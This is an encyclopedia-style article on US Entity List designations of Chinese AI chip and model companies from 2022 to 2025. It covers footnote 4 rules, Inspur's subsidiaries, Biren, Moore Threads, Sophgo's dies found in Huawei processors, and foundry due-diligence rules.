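# US Entity List designations of Chinese AI chip designers and model developers, 2022–2025

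## How the Entity List works, and why Inspur was listed twice

The Entity List is a US government register of foreign companies, institutes and people to whom suppliers may not send covered goods, software or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, keeps the list. Between December 2022 and September 2025, BIS added several Chinese organisations that work on artificial intelligence, including the chip designers Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and Sophgo, the server maker Inspur, and the AI model developers Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

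Over the same years, the United States also restricted the sale of advanced chips to anyone in China. A Chinese company that could not buy the best American processors after its listing may have been unable to buy them before it. Assessing a listing's effect on a firm therefore requires separating it from the effect of these broader restrictions.

A listing works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US export rules. An item is "subject to the EAR" if the United States claims control over it, wherever the item is. Once BIS lists a company, anyone who wants to send it such an item needs a licence, whether they are an American exporter, a German distributor reselling American parts, or a Chinese firm passing them on to another. Most of the exceptions that let exporters ship without a licence also no longer apply.

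### Who decides, and on what evidence

An interagency panel, the End-User Review Committee, decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy Departments have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. The committee adds a party by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed. Even so, in the rule that listed Zhipu AI (Federal Register, 2025), BIS also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, citing closer energy cooperation with India.

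To list a party, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is well short of proof and covers conduct that has not happened yet. BIS publishes a reason for each group of companies, usually in a few sentences, but leaves out the underlying facts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual requirements to give advance notice and take public comments. The main relief is for goods already in transit. When BIS listed Inspur's subsidiaries on 25 March 2025, shipments then aboard a carrier had until 24 April to arrive.

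Each entry also sets the standard by which BIS judges licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, while under a policy of denial its policy is to refuse. Neither is formally a ban, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said in a press release that exporters "can always apply for a license".

### Footnote 4, step by step

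An ordinary listing leaves a large gap for chip companies. Most Chinese AI chip firms are fabless, so they design chips and pay a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. A chip made in Taiwan is not an American product, so an ordinary listing may not cover it. BIS controls such chips through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In October 2022 it created a version of this rule for certain listed parties, whose entries it marks with footnote 4.

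Suppose two fabless companies in Shanghai design the same chip, and each orders a batch from the same foundry in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put both companies on the Entity List, but only the first company's entry has footnote 4. The chip contains no American parts, never passes through the United States, and is too weak to fall under the US limits on advanced chips. Section 734.9 of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets two tests.

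1. The first test concerns how the foundry makes the chip. A foreign-made item passes if the plant, or a "major component" of the plant, is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, testing machines included. The Taiwanese foundry uses such tools, so both batches pass.
2. The second test concerns the customer. The supplier must have "knowledge" that a footnote 4 party is the purchaser, consignee or end user, or that the item will go into something that such a party makes, buys or orders. Only the first designer's batch passes.
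3. The first batch has passed both tests and is now subject to the EAR. The foundry needs a US licence to deliver it, and BIS will presumably refuse. The second batch stays outside the EAR, and the foundry can deliver it without asking Washington. The second designer still needs a licence for anything that is subject to the EAR in its own right, such as American chip-design software.

After the Biren and Moore Threads listings, the US law firm Hughes Hubbard likewise concluded that foundries need a licence before sending chips to a marked firm or anyone acting on its behalf. Because the rule also covers goods that a marked firm "ordered", a foundry needs a licence if it knows that an unlisted assembler is buying the chip to build it into a server for a marked designer.

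Product-based controls restrict processors above certain performance levels for every buyer in China, listed or not. A listing with footnote 4 applies to a particular buyer and covers "any item" made with the relevant US technology, however weak that item is (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)*, 2024). If the two Shanghai designers had ordered a top-end AI processor, the foundry would have needed a licence for both batches, regardless of footnote 4.

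### The AI-related listings

Two months after creating the footnote 4 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it to a large part of China's AI chip industry. Its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) took effect on 16 December 2022 and named 36 parties, including 21 that BIS described as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES counted ten Cambricon companies among the 21. Others belonged to China Electronics Technology Group, a state electronics conglomerate, and one was the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

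BIS listed the 21 entities on two grounds: they had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernisation, and they either were government organisations that support the military or had close ties to them. The same rule listed the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies because of the risk that it would pass goods to Huawei, but did not apply footnote 4 to it. The committee therefore decides separately for each party whether to apply footnote 4.

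By September 2025, six more rules had added AI-related listings. All appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The dates are when each rule took effect.

| Date | Firms | Number of entities | Stated reason | Footnote 4 | Licence standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | Cambricon, China Electronics Technology Group units and others | 21 of 36 in the rule | Acquiring US-origin items for military modernisation; ties to bodies that support the military | Yes | Presumption of denial |
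| 2 March 2023 | Inspur Group, Loongson, 4Paradigm and three research bodies | 6 of 37 | Acquiring US-origin items for military modernisation | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| 17 October 2023 | Biren and Moore Threads | 13 | Developing advanced computing chips that can serve weapons and surveillance | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| 16 January 2025 | Sophgo and linked companies | 16 | Developing advanced computing chips; supplying Chinese public security bodies; risk of diversion to Huawei | Yes | Presumption of denial |
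| 16 January 2025 | Zhipu AI | 10 of 11 | Advancing military modernisation through AI research | No | Presumption of denial |
| 25 March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing Innovation Wisdom | 2 of 12 | Acquiring US-origin items for military modernisation; developing AI models and chips for defence purposes | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| 25 March 2025 | Six Inspur subsidiaries | 6 of 12 | Contributing to supercomputers for military use | Yes | Policy of denial |
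| 25 March 2025 | Nettrix, Suma, Suma-USI and Henan Dingxin | 4 of 12 | Developing exascale supercomputers; manufacturing for Sugon | Yes | Policy of denial |
| 12 September 2025 | Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics group, including Sino IC | 7 companies in 9 of 32 entries | Acquiring US-origin items for military modernisation; work in advanced computing; supplying the military and security services | Only Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics Co. and Sino IC | Presumption of denial |

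Many of these reasons concern purchases, or attempted purchases, that would benefit the Chinese military. For Biren and Moore Threads, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) cites only their development of advanced chips and how others could use those chips. For Sophgo, the bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published that January, also cites the risk that goods would reach Huawei.

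The last row shows that the committee can set different restrictions for companies it lists together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) placed all seven Fudan companies under the presumption of denial but gave only two of them footnote 4. BIS explained that these two help to produce high-performance computing chips, including chips for AI. A foundry abroad can still supply the other five without a US licence if neither footnote 4 company is involved in the deal and no other rule covers the chip.

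### Inspur: the parent in 2023, the subsidiaries in 2025

Inspur builds servers, including the AI servers companies use to train and run models. When BIS first listed it, Chinese analysts estimated that it held over half of the domestic AI server market, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist*, which also ranked it second in the world. Shares in Inspur's publicly traded units fell on the news.

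For the first listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) names only one Inspur company, the parent, Inspur Group Co., Ltd. An entry applies to the legal entity it names, so this one did not cover Inspur's subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities. BIS plainly knew this, since it had named Cambricon's companies one by one less than three months earlier.

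Inspur Group, the parent, was listed with footnote 4, but the footnote covered foreign-made parts only if the group was a party to the deal or had made, bought or ordered the equipment the parts went into. A subsidiary buying on its own account could therefore still deal with American suppliers. The product-based controls applied to it as to every Chinese buyer, so it could buy processors only below the performance limits, along with the many other parts of a server.

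It is unclear how much Inspur's subsidiaries bought through this opening. In a March 2025 report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units*, Reuters wrote that chip companies were trying in 2023 to work out whether they had to stop supplying the subsidiaries, and that executives of the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD faced questions about their dealings with Inspur. Reuters could not determine whether the two companies had continued selling. Nvidia declined to comment, and AMD did not immediately respond.

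In *US closes some tech export control loopholes; Support for private business; DeepSeek* (2025), Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, called chip sales to Inspur a known loophole. He predicted that closing it would hurt the revenue of big US chip firms, and asked why the previous Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had left it open. Sales to Inspur therefore seem likely to have continued, though neither supplier confirmed them.

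On 25 March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List, five in mainland China and Hong Kong and one in Taiwan (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). BIS stated that they had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military end use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire US-origin items for Chinese government or military supercomputer projects. All six received footnote 4 and a policy of denial, a stricter standard than BIS had set for their parent in 2023.

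One of the six is Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the server business, also known as IEIT Systems. Its entry lists eight aliases and nineteen addresses. The addresses include the same street number in Jinan on "Inspur Road", "Wave Road" and "Langchao Road", which look like three English versions of one Chinese name. Suppliers check customers against the list by name and address, so BIS has to anticipate the different versions.

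On the same day, BIS listed Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin for their part in a different supercomputer effort. BIS said they had helped develop Chinese exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. It said they had also provided significant manufacturing capabilities to Sugon, a server maker that BIS had listed in June 2019 for building supercomputers that military users operate. Bishop describes Suma as a subsidiary of Sugon and Nettrix as its "effective cutout", meaning a go-between that buys what Sugon cannot. BIS did not go that far in the rule. If Bishop is right, Sugon had a way around its listing for more than five years, compared with two for Inspur.

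These ten companies were among 80 parties that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added that day. The bureau's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) lists limiting China's high-performance and exascale computing for military purposes first among the aims. Inspur Group did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not reach Nettrix or the two Suma companies. China's foreign ministry condemned the listings and promised measures to protect Chinese companies, and its embassy in Washington accused the United States of using military issues as a pretext to politicise trade and technology. Neither the ministry nor the embassy addressed the specific charges, and BIS published no evidence for them, so outsiders have little basis for checking either side's claims.

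### The Affiliates Rule

Six months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule for subsidiaries. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), published on 30 September, automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Indirect ownership counts, and BIS adds stakes together, so a firm is covered if one listed company holds 30 percent of it and another holds 20 percent. If either owner has the footnote 4 mark, the foreign direct product rule also applies to the firm.

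The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. Shortly before that year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. Entity List restrictions currently don't apply to a subsidiary of a listed company unless the subsidiary has its own entry.

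BIS argues that the rule prevents diversion, in which a listed company gets goods it can't buy itself through a company it owns. Without the rule, the committee has to find each subsidiary and vote on it, and the parent can set up a new one in the meantime. An automatic test removes that delay, which in Inspur's case was two years between the listing of the parent and the listing of its subsidiaries.

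One objection to the Affiliates Rule is the burden on suppliers. A supplier can look up a name on a list, but tracing indirect and combined shareholdings in Chinese private companies is much harder, and the supplier carries the legal risk of getting it wrong. Another objection, one of principle, is that the rule would restrict a firm because of who owns it, even if the firm makes something harmless and has never dealt with the military, whereas the committee may list a company only on specific facts about that company.

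The 50 percent threshold can miss companies that a parent controls with a smaller stake, as well as go-betweens with no ownership link. Nettrix could be such a case if Bishop describes it correctly. BIS's March 2025 rule calls the six Inspur companies subsidiaries but gives no shareholdings, so it is unclear whether an ownership test would have caught all of them in 2023. The Affiliates Rule would work best against wholly owned subsidiaries, and the committee would still have to list companies with looser ties by name.

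BIS has not yet responded to the public comments on the rule, and says it will consider them in later rulemaking. The ownership test comes back into force in January 2027 unless BIS extends the suspension again.

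## Biren and Moore Threads, October 2023

Biren and Moore Threads are fabless designers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally built to draw images and now used for most AI computing. Biren was founded in 2019 and is based in Shanghai. Its co-founders include Zhang Wen, a former president of the face-recognition company SenseTime, and Jiao Guofang, who worked at Qualcomm and Huawei, according to The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO*. In 2022 Biren unveiled the BR100, which it said could match the H100, then Nvidia's most advanced AI processor.

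Moore Threads started work in Beijing in October 2020 under Zhang Jianzhong, who had run Nvidia's business in China. It designs GPUs for both graphics and AI, and had released four generations by 2024, according to TrendForce. Its main AI product is now the MTT S5000.

### Biren and the October 2022 controls

Biren ran into US export controls a year before it was added to the Entity List. The product-based controls of October 2022 covered processors that crossed both a threshold for computing power and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS set the second threshold at 600 gigabytes a second. Data exchange speed matters because developers train large models on many processors that must keep passing results to each other. Bloomberg reported that month that TSMC had suspended production for Biren while it worked out whether the controls applied.

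The controls did not apply to a chip that stayed below either threshold. In November 2022 the Financial Times reported that Biren had lowered the BR100's stated transfer rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes a second. Nvidia similarly designed the A800 and H800, versions of its processors with slower links, for Chinese buyers.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the old criteria for AI processors with simpler ones based on computing power. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. A processor with a TPP of 4,800 or more now falls under the controls however slowly it communicates. A second test covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have enough computing power per square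 millimetre of silicon, so that buyers cannot simply combine many small chips.

By Biren's published figures, the BR100 performs about 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore about 16,400, more than three times the limit, and slowing its links would not exempt it. The US law firm Simpson Thacher wrote in a client memo, *美国对中国半导体出口管制全面升级* (2023), that performance alone was now enough to trigger the controls, and that it expected them to cover the A800 and H800 too.

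### The listing and the reason for it

BIS listed the two companies on 17 October 2023, the day it announced the new chip criteria. The 13 entries cover seven companies with Biren in their names, three Moore Threads companies, Light Cloud, Superburning Semiconductor and Suzhou Xinyan Holdings. All 13 entries carry footnote 4 and a presumption of denial for license applications.

Because their Entity List entries carried footnote 4, Biren and Moore Threads needed a licence to have chips made in Taiwan even if the chips fell below the new thresholds, while unlisted Chinese designers needed no licence for such chips.

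The Bureau of Industry and Security based the listing on the AI capabilities that such chips make possible for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It did not allege any particular sale to the Chinese military or any purchase on its behalf.

One argument for listing a company on these grounds is that the same processor can train a commercial chatbot or a model that helps design weapons, and its designer may never learn which. If BIS waits for proof of a military sale, it will act only after the chips have been delivered. The legal standard also allows listing without such proof, since the committee may act on a "significant risk" of future involvement.

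The objection to this reasoning is that it applies to every competent AI chip designer in China, and BIS did not list them all. BIS published no threshold explaining why it chose these two. To remove the grounds for their listing, Biren and Moore Threads would have to give up their main business, whereas a company accused of supplying the military can try to stop doing so.

The listing also restricts more than BIS's stated reason supports. BIS's concern is with advanced chips, which the product-based controls already cover, so the listing mainly adds control over weaker chips and ordinary supplies. BIS could have argued that sales of weaker chips pay for the development of stronger ones, which is plausible for young companies with large losses, but it did not do so in the rule.

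### Protests, job cuts and new suppliers

Both companies strongly objected to the decision, and Biren said it would ask the US government to review it. Li Panpan reported that Zhang Jianzhong wrote to Moore Threads' staff in November 2023, telling them there was "a long road ahead" but that nothing would affect the company's determination to continue. Press reports that month also described job cuts and a reorganisation at the company.

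The most serious loss was access to TSMC. The Standard reports that the listing prevented Biren from using TSMC, and Caixin Global's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025) reports the same for Moore Threads' high-performance chips. Caixin adds that Moore Threads had to look for new suppliers, which may have raised its costs and slowed its research.

Moore Threads nevertheless kept releasing products after the listing. In December 2023, it launched a cluster of 1,000 GPU cards, and by the end of 2024 it had a 10,000-card version. The company said the 1,000-card cluster could train a model with 130 billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns) in 56 days, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-sanctioned Chinese chip start-up Moore Threads unveils GPU-based computing centre*. Connecting many processors is one way to make up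 for weaker ones. By 2024, such clusters brought in more than 40 percent of Moore Threads' sales.

The two companies were still partly subject to US law after they moved to Chinese foundries. Under footnote 4, a Chinese foundry that uses American machines also needs a licence to supply Biren. But BIS is far less likely to detect or punish a delivery between two companies in China than one from TSMC, which depends on American equipment and customers.

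### What the accounts show

Both companies later went public and had to publish accounts. The main sources are Shanghai Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and Moore Threads' listing announcement for its Shanghai offering, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2025). Moore Threads' 2023 revenue comes from TrendForce, and its 2025 research spending comes from the Shanghai Securities News article *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026).

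| Million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren: revenue | 0.5 | 62 | 337 | 1,035 |
| Biren: adjusted loss | 1,038 | 1,051 | 767 | 874 |
| Biren: research spending | – | – | 827 | 1,476 |
| Moore Threads: revenue | 46 | 124 | 438 | 702 (first half) |
| Moore Threads: net loss | 1,894 | 1,703 | 1,618 | 271 (first half) |
| Moore Threads: research spending | 1,116 | 1,334 | 1,359 | 1,305 |

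Biren's adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, the costs of its share offering and changes in the value of investors' rights to sell their shares back. Revaluing those rights accounted for about 15.5 billion yuan of the 16.5 billion yuan loss Biren reported for 2025. The rights ended when the company's shares began trading.

Neither company's revenue fell after the listing. Biren had almost no sales before it, so we cannot tell from its accounts what it would have sold with access to TSMC. Biren's adjusted loss did not rise much in 2023 either. Tom's Hardware reports that the listing contributed to a loss of 108.7 million yuan that year, which can be only part of Biren's total 2023 loss of 1,744 million yuan.

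Moore Threads told investors that the listing places "certain" limits on buying American materials and on using research tools and intellectual property that contain American technology. It said it had adjusted its supply chain and warned that changing suppliers could bring extra costs. It gave no figure for the cost of the listing.

Moore Threads' advance payments to suppliers give some idea of the pressure it was under. They rose from 76 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 567 million a year later and 1,135 million in mid-2025. The company attributes the rise to its growing business and to changed circumstances that require it to order early and pay part of the price up front. The share of its purchases from related companies also rose, from 7 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2024. The listing probably accounts for some of this, although a fast-growing chip company would have had to pay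 more in advance anyway.

The listing did not stop either company from raising money. Moore Threads sold 70 million shares at 114.28 yuan each, raising about 8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion). That price valued the company at more than 120 times its 2024 revenue, and the shares still rose by over 400 percent on their first day of trading, 5 December 2025. Biren went public in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026, raising HK$5.58 billion (about $717 million). Small investors applied for about 2,348 times the shares offered to them, according to The Star's *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO* (2026). By July, Biren was seeking another $900 million, 60 percent of it to commercialise and mass-produce its next generation of GPUs, as Cao (2026) reported in *China's Biren seeks US$900m to fund GPU push and challenge Nvidia*.

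The Entity List restricts goods, software and technology but does not cover purchases of a listed company's shares. By September 2026, units of Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan were among the ten largest holders of Moore Threads' freely tradable shares, the Shanghai Securities News reported.

Sales rose much faster in 2026. Biren's revenue for the first half of the year was $183.9 million, nearly 2,000 percent more than a year earlier, according to Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026). The percentage is so large partly because the earlier figure was only about $9 million. Moore Threads had told investors that it might make its first annual profit in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned 49 million yuan on revenue of 1,552 million yuan and made its first quarterly profit excluding one-off items.

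Despite that profit, Moore Threads' operations used 3.3 billion yuan of cash in the first nine months of 2026, as it built up inventory and paid suppliers. At the end of September it held 3.36 billion yuan of inventory, more than its revenue for those nine months.

Hart attributes Biren's growth to Chinese technology companies switching to domestic processors as US export controls tightened. The Tom's Hardware article *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* likewise credits the withdrawal of Nvidia and AMD from the Chinese market. If so, the product-based controls helped these companies by removing their strongest competitors, even as the listing made it harder for them to manufacture chips.

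### Listed and unlisted designers

MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX also design AI processors in China, but BIS named none of them in its AI-related listings between December 2022 and September 2025. Since all three faced the same product-based controls as Biren and Moore Threads, comparing the two groups gives a rough test of the added effect of being listed.

The clearest difference was access to TSMC. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had submitted less powerful designs to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with the new limits. Biren and Moore Threads could not do the same because they were on the Entity List.

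*摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* (Zheng, 2026) gives results for Moore Threads, MetaX and Cambricon for the first nine months of 2026. The MetaX figures are the company's own forecast.

| Designer | On the Entity List | Revenue (million yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Since December 2022 | 9,526 | 107% | 3,715 |
| Moore Threads | Since October 2023 | 3,289 | 319% | 38 |
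| MetaX | No | 2,541–3,106 | 106–151% | 587–717 |

Judging by its growth rate, MetaX, which was not on the Entity List, had revenue of about 1,240 million yuan in the same months of 2025, compared with 785 million for Moore Threads. Moore Threads overtook it within a year. This would be consistent with the Entity List designation delaying Moore Threads while it changed suppliers, but not permanently holding down its sales.

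MetaX still makes far more profit than Moore Threads on similar revenue. Higher supply costs might explain part of the gap, but Moore Threads also spent 1.34 billion yuan on research in those nine months, about 41 percent of its revenue. Cambricon is the strongest evidence against a lasting effect from listing, since it has been on the Entity List longest and is the largest and most profitable of the three.

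Companies that stayed off the list were not guaranteed an easy time either. Enflame was planning to raise $893 million in Shanghai in August 2026, and Levi Li (2026), in *China GPU race, Part 2*, saw the offering as a sign of both the opportunity and the financial strain facing Chinese AI chip suppliers. The comparison can suggest a delay but not measure it, because there are so few companies and a boom in demand helped all of them.

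Economists have better data on the American side. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, combines export-control listings with records of which US companies supply which Chinese customers. Suppliers whose customers came under controls became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. The report found no sign that these suppliers replaced the lost business in the United States or allied countries. The suppliers' shares underperformed, losing about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

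These are average effects across many listings, and they probably overstate what American companies lost over Biren, which had almost no revenue and can't have been a large customer. The finding about untargeted customers matters more here. If suppliers also pull back from unlisted Chinese companies, then other companies' listings may have hurt MetaX and Enflame too, and comparing those two with Moore Threads would understate the full effect.

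### Market share and the limits of Chinese manufacturing

Chinese chips made up about 35 percent of the market for AI accelerator cards in China's data centres in 2024, according to research firm IDC's figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward* (2025). Hart cites a projection that Huawei alone will hold roughly 60 percent of China's AI chip market at the end of 2026. The two figures may not measure the same market, and the second is a forecast on a small trade site, but they suggest that domestic designers have gone from a minority of sales to a majority.

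Supply now constrains these companies more than demand does. They depend on a few Chinese foundries, above all SMIC, the country's largest, and compete with Huawei for SMIC's most advanced production. Hart estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C, which SMIC makes, runs language models at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Memory is another bottleneck because AI processors need stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the die. Since December 2024, the United States has restricted sales of this memory to all buyers in China, whether or not they are on the Entity List.

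BIS tightened the product-based controls again on 16 November 2026. The new rule places stricter requirements on foundries and chip-packaging companies, and requires licences worldwide for certain deals in advanced chips whose designers lack BIS approval. Shares in Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX fell to record lows, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. An industry analyst told Yicai that even designers with enough orders might have to reconsider when and on what scale they could secure production.

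Biren responded that it had already replaced the affected components and services with Chinese or in-house ones. It now buys chip manufacturing and packaging from Chinese suppliers, Yicai reported, citing 21st Century Business Herald. This does not show where those suppliers get their machines or where Biren gets its memory. Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX, which BIS had not listed, also pointed to their Chinese supply chains. The listing forced Biren to leave TSMC in 2023, but by late 2026 the broader controls were pushing its unlisted rivals towards the same Chinese suppliers.

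## Sophgo and the TSMC-made chips in Huawei's processors, January 2025

Sophgo, also known as Sophon, is a fabless chip designer based in Beijing. It is an affiliate of Bitmain, a supplier of bitcoin mining equipment, and the two companies share a founder, Micree Zhan. BIS listed Sophgo in January 2025, three months after researchers found a die matching one of Sophgo's TSMC orders inside a Huawei AI processor. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a processor may contain several.

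Huawei could not lawfully have ordered that die itself, because BIS had put the company on the Entity List in May 2019 and extended the restrictions to foreign-made chips in 2020. Sophgo was not on the list, so TSMC could supply it without a licence as long as the chips stayed below the performance limits that applied to all Chinese buyers and TSMC did not know they were going to Huawei.

### From the teardown to the listing

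In October 2024, TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that TSMC had manufactured a key computing die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) reports that the die matched a chip Sophgo had ordered. TSMC informed the US government and suspended shipments to Sophgo the same month. In November, according to Taiwan News, the United States told TSMC to halt production of advanced AI chips for China. BIS announced Sophgo's Entity List designation on 15 January 2025, and it took effect the next day.

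Sophgo said on its website that it "has never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". The match indicates whose order TSMC was filling, but not how the dies reached Huawei or who, if anyone, at Sophgo knew. Sophgo's denial could be true if someone diverted the dies without its knowledge. Huawei did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

The listing covers 14 entities in China and two in Singapore (Sophgo Technologies Pte. Ltd. and PowerAir Pte. Ltd.). The Bureau of Industry and Security based all 16 entries on the companies' work on advanced chips, their dealings with Chinese public security bodies and a "risk of diversion to Huawei".

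BIS did not state in the rule that Sophgo had already passed anything to Huawei, although the teardown had been public for three months. In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025), BIS described Sophgo and other listed companies as acting "at the behest of Beijing", a charge that does not appear in the rule.

BIS also did not separately describe PowerAir's role. Press reports earlier in January said TSMC had ended its dealings with PowerAir after reviewing its customers.

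TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo before the listing, so the new restrictions mattered more for Sophgo's other suppliers. The restrictions include footnote 4 for all 16 entities.

The rule also contains a small example of how hard it is to control companies by name, since BIS announced the addition of Chengdu Suanfeng Technology in the explanatory text but listed Chengdu Suanze Technology in the entry itself.

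### How many dies reached Huawei

The public estimates are rough. In a letter to BIS, John Moolenaar (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Huawei obtained "millions" of Ascend dies from TSMC through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, and that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million. He cited SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, for both figures. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, put the number of dies at "potentially millions".

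An estimate based on spending depends on the price of a wafer and the number of usable dies on it. If, for illustration, a wafer costs $10,000 and yields 50 usable dies, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers and 2.5 million usable dies. The total is 2 million at 40 usable dies per wafer and 3 million at 60.

Estimating the number of finished processors also requires an assumption about how many survive packaging. Each Ascend 910C contains two of these computing dies, which Huawei's suppliers must join in one package with high-bandwidth memory. Some packages fail, and both dies are then lost. If Huawei received 2 million dies and 75 percent of the resulting 1 million pairs survived packaging, it would have 750,000 finished processors. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

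| Dies delivered | 60% survive packaging | 75% survive | 90% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 600,000 | 750,000 | 900,000 |
| 3 million | 900,000 | 1,125,000 | 1,350,000 |

The Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips domestically in 2025, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), the same committee under another name. SMIC makes the dies for these chips. Even the lowest figure in the table equals three years of that output, and 750,000 processors would equal almost four years. By Hart's estimate of the 910C's speed, 750,000 of them would match about 450,000 to 525,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

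These totals are upper limits on what Huawei could build from the dies, because it used some of them in the 910B and needed enough high-bandwidth memory to finish the rest. The 2025 projection could be too low, since the department that made it runs the export controls and had an interest in showing that they worked. Unless the projection is far too low, TSMC had probably delivered several years' worth of Huawei's domestic production before BIS listed Sophgo.

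### The presumption in the foundry due diligence rule

BIS released a second rule with the listing. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained why BIS's earlier guidance to foundries had fallen short. Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

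Foundries also had trouble checking what customers told them. Contracts could prevent them from analysing a customer's design files, and BIS acknowledged that it is hard to judge a chip's performance from a design file. BIS therefore chose criteria that foundries can verify more easily. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can get the transistor count of the finished product from the company that packages it.

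The rule reversed the starting point. As the US law firm Covington explains, foundries and packaging companies must now presume that a logic chip is a restricted data-centre AI chip if it is made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or uses non-planar transistors, which have a three-dimensional structure. The requirement for a licence applied worldwide. In the January 2025 version, a supplier could overcome the presumption in three ways:

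1. A designer that BIS trusts attests that the chip's total processing performance and performance density, its computing power relative to its area, are below the limits.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other places under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
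3. A packaging company on a BIS list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

Trusted designers may be "approved" or "authorised". BIS vets approved designers and publishes their names. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and Taiwan's MediaTek. A designer that is not on the list can be authorised if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries and does not have a Chinese parent company. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.

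Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers would have had to apply for approval to keep it, and it would have lasted only 180 days after they applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026, which also gave BIS more time to process applications.

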